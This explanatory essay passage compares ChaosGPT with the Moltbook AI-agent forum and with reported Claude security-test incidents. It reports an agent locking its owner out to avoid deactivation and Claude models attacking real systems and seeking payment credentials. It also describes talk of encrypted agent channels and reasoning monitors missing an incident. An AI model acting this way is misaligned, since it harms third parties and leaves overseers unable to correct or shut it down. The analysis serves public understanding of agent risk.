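The closest later parallel to ChaosGPT was Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened on 28 January 2026 and was meant for AI agents only. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that can operate its owner's computer. Parekh, in *AI*, named Auto-GPT as an earlier experiment of the same kind. An OpenClaw agent has a personality file that its owner can edit. Every few hours, the agent reads the forum and decides whether to post.

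Within days, posts appeared about machine consciousness, private channels and the end of human rule. Agents also had a religion, Crustafarianism, with its own scripture. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* explains that OpenClaw's original theme was lobsters. Fortune (2026) quoted a science website's headline warning of a "total purge" of humanity.

Some of the posts could have come from ChaosGPT. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) reproduces one titled "Rise Up Machines: Subjugate Humanity and Enslave the Biological Error". The text is full of bugles, muskets and bayonet charges, which suggests that the agent's owner had given it the persona of an old soldier.

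Nakajima's posts, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Welcome to Moltbook*, reported that the bots had set up private channels and were discussing encrypted ones. He wrote, "oh great they have a religion now," and wondered whether they would unionize next. But he told readers to be skeptical, because owners could change an agent's system prompt to make it bring up such topics. He also suggested that the talk of encryption might be a clever way to advertise a tool to agents, though he still thought that AIs really were discussing these things.

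### How much of Moltbook people wrote

Some of the "agents" on Moltbook may not have been agents. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reports a security hole that let anyone post under any agent's name. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* adds that people had faked many of the Moltbook screenshots and stories that spread most widely on X.

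*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who steps in will make those intervals irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

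Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents that posted at irregular intervals.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an OpenClaw agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If nobody interferes and the agent posts with probability *q* at each waking, its score will be about √(1 − *q*), so it will count as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its wakings. An agent that posts on 22% of them would score 0.88, the same score Li found for the author of the first anti-human manifesto. That author could have been under a person's direction or an agent that had run for days without human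 intervention.

The opposite error is also possible, because an owner could write a call for revolution into the personality file and leave the agent to repeat it on schedule.

Li's other evidence comes from a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, and Li concluded that this content had depended on people. That may be right, but interest in the joke could also have faded. Li also contradicts himself about the restart, writing in one place that every agent needed its owner's help to return and in another that the scheduled ones did not.

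Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 agent owners and surveyed 53. Fifty of the 53 had changed their agent's set-up. One interviewee wanted his agent to stand out from the beginning. Another didn't much care what his agent wrote as long as it earned karma, the forum's points. The study's title comes from a third, who had given his agent books and long conversations rather than a narrow task, and then watched to see if it would do anything new. Lai and colleagues recruited mostly owners of unusual agents, so the typical owner may have done less.

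People clearly shaped a lot of Moltbook, but they didn't need to write most of it. The blogger Scott Alexander asked his copy of Claude to take part, and its comments were much like the other comments on the site.

### What the agents were after

A reader can compare ChaosGPT's output with its five goals. It is harder to tell what prompted a Moltbook post because each agent's input included other agents' recent posts and the site's own suggestions. For example, agents constantly referred to "my human". The phrase may have come from the site rather than from a shared culture, since Li found similar wording in the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

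There is better evidence that the private language was the agents' own idea. Platformer describes how one agent's complaint that "the humans are screenshotting us" led others to propose a language for agents only. The owner of one of these agents reportedly hadn't prompted the proposal, and Li could not tell whether the theme came from people. Secret machine languages are common in science fiction, though, so the agents could have been role-playing even if no owner suggested the idea.

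It is also unclear what goal secrecy would have served. An agent called eudaemon_0, which wrote a much-shared post about encryption, said that its owner could read everything it wrote and that the encryption was to keep third parties out. In another case, the agent said a new language would be more efficient. Neither explanation proves much about the cause of the posts, but both fit an assistant's job at least as well as a conspiracy.

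The agents rarely followed anything up. Li found that 93.8% of comments were direct replies to a post, with no conversation below them, and that agents returned a comment only about 1% of the time. Alexander describes one exception in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, in which eudaemon_0 took *ikhlas*, the Islamic idea of sincerity, from an agent that reminded its owner of prayer times, and made it a central part of its philosophy. That influence was more lasting than anything in the ChaosGPT videos, but it didn't involve acquiring resources.

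The screenshots people chose to share made Moltbook look much stranger than it was. When Alexander first toured the site, the most popular post of all time was about a routine coding job, and the second most popular was a complaint about memory limits. Even before the shutdown, only about one post in 230 was anti-human.

A story about an OpenClaw agent would, if true, be better evidence than ChaosGPT. The agent's owner reportedly gave it the goal "save the environment", and it began spamming the forum with advice to save water by writing shorter comments. When the owner tried to stop it, he was locked out of his accounts, and a friend eventually had to unplug the computer. The agent posted that it had locked him out because the risk of deactivation was unacceptable.

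Here the reported goal was harmless and didn't mention survival, unlike the goals given to ChaosGPT. But the full prompt and logs are missing, and the owner had not answered questions about a possible hoax when Mowshowitz wrote. The agent's post included the line "Do not resist", a phrase typical of film robots. Mowshowitz guessed that it began as a joke and then got out of hand.

### Claude models on real systems

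A much better documented case of overreach involved little drama of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. The models were taking security tests that required them to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they were not told which systems were off limits.

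In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email service and continued the task.

This is the kind of resource-seeking the flight-booking example was meant to illustrate. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the prompt didn't tell the model to look for money. Money would have helped with the task, and the model tried to get some, then tried another way when the first attempt failed. It also seems to have stopped seeking money once it no longer needed any. Entrepreneur-GPT, by contrast, didn't get far enough to identify that it couldn't pay for a domain name.

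The assigned task was a cyberattack, so the case doesn't show that an agent would do this during a harmless task such as booking a flight. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

Anthropic concluded that the models were pursuing the task they had been given. It found no sign of further goals, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. It did find that the models were reckless, pressing on even when this could do harm, and that they reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real.

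Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, which Anthropic later regretted. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran it from points in the middle of the incident, with edits that made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Nobody ran a similar test to check the "thoughts" ChaosGPT wrote in 2023.

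Anthropic also knew the size of its search, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four. Few of those runs gave a model the opportunity to behave this way, so the scan doesn't show that the behavior is rare when the opportunity arises. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

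### A false alarm or an early warning?

Writers in 2025 and 2026 mostly describe Auto-GPT as a product that came too early. Lee uses it to explain what the models of the time lacked. *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw* recalls loops, invented answers and deafening hype, then warns that "this time the agents actually work—and that's the problem". *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead includes AutoGPT as a case study of gaps in the defenses of AI agents.

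Moltbook revived the argument over whether ChaosGPT was a joke or a warning. Kantrowitz (2026) wrote in *MoltBook Is A Warning* that Moltbook's bots were mostly role-playing this time, but asked what would happen when they weren't.

The 2023 episodes arguably taught people to dismiss the risk. ChaosGPT was many people's first example of a dangerous agent, and it was ridiculous. Kahn assured *Fortune*'s readers in 2023 that BabyAGI was "not Skynet in diapers", and three years later a report on Moltbook in Fortune (2026) had the subheading "Skynet is not here, experts say". Both statements were true, but people who keep hearing this may stop checking. They may also have learned to look for the wrong thing, an agent that declares harmful aims. ChaosGPT announced that it would destroy humanity and then did almost nothing, while the Claude models that broke into real companies wrote about finishing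 an exercise.

People's behavior in 2026 doesn't suggest they had learned much caution. Willison noticed that some users were buying a separate computer for OpenClaw so that it couldn't wreck their main one, but still connecting it to their private email. One commenter wrote that Moltbook had changed their view of AI from a threat worth monitoring to "dear God, what have we done?" If ChaosGPT had been an effective warning, that person would presumably have been worried sooner.

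The case that the episodes prepared people is stronger for those already paying close attention. Willison wrote about the danger of a rogue digital assistant in April 2023, and he referred back to that warning when explaining why he hadn't dared to install OpenClaw. Nakajima immediately pointed out that owners could have planted the alarming topics. Harlan Stewart traced several viral screenshots to marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist, although real ones would have supported the warnings about AI catastrophe that his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long made.

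It is hard to know how much of this care came from the 2023 runs, since the same people might have been just as careful without them. Mowshowitz had welcomed weak agents in 2023 because they would give people practice, and he welcomed Moltbook for much the same reason. He called it a wake-up call and a valuable experiment, and was glad it was happening while the agents were still mostly harmless.

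That argument works only if the practice teaches people to judge agents by what they do. Anthropic had some trouble doing this in its own monitoring. It tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat it as a simulation.
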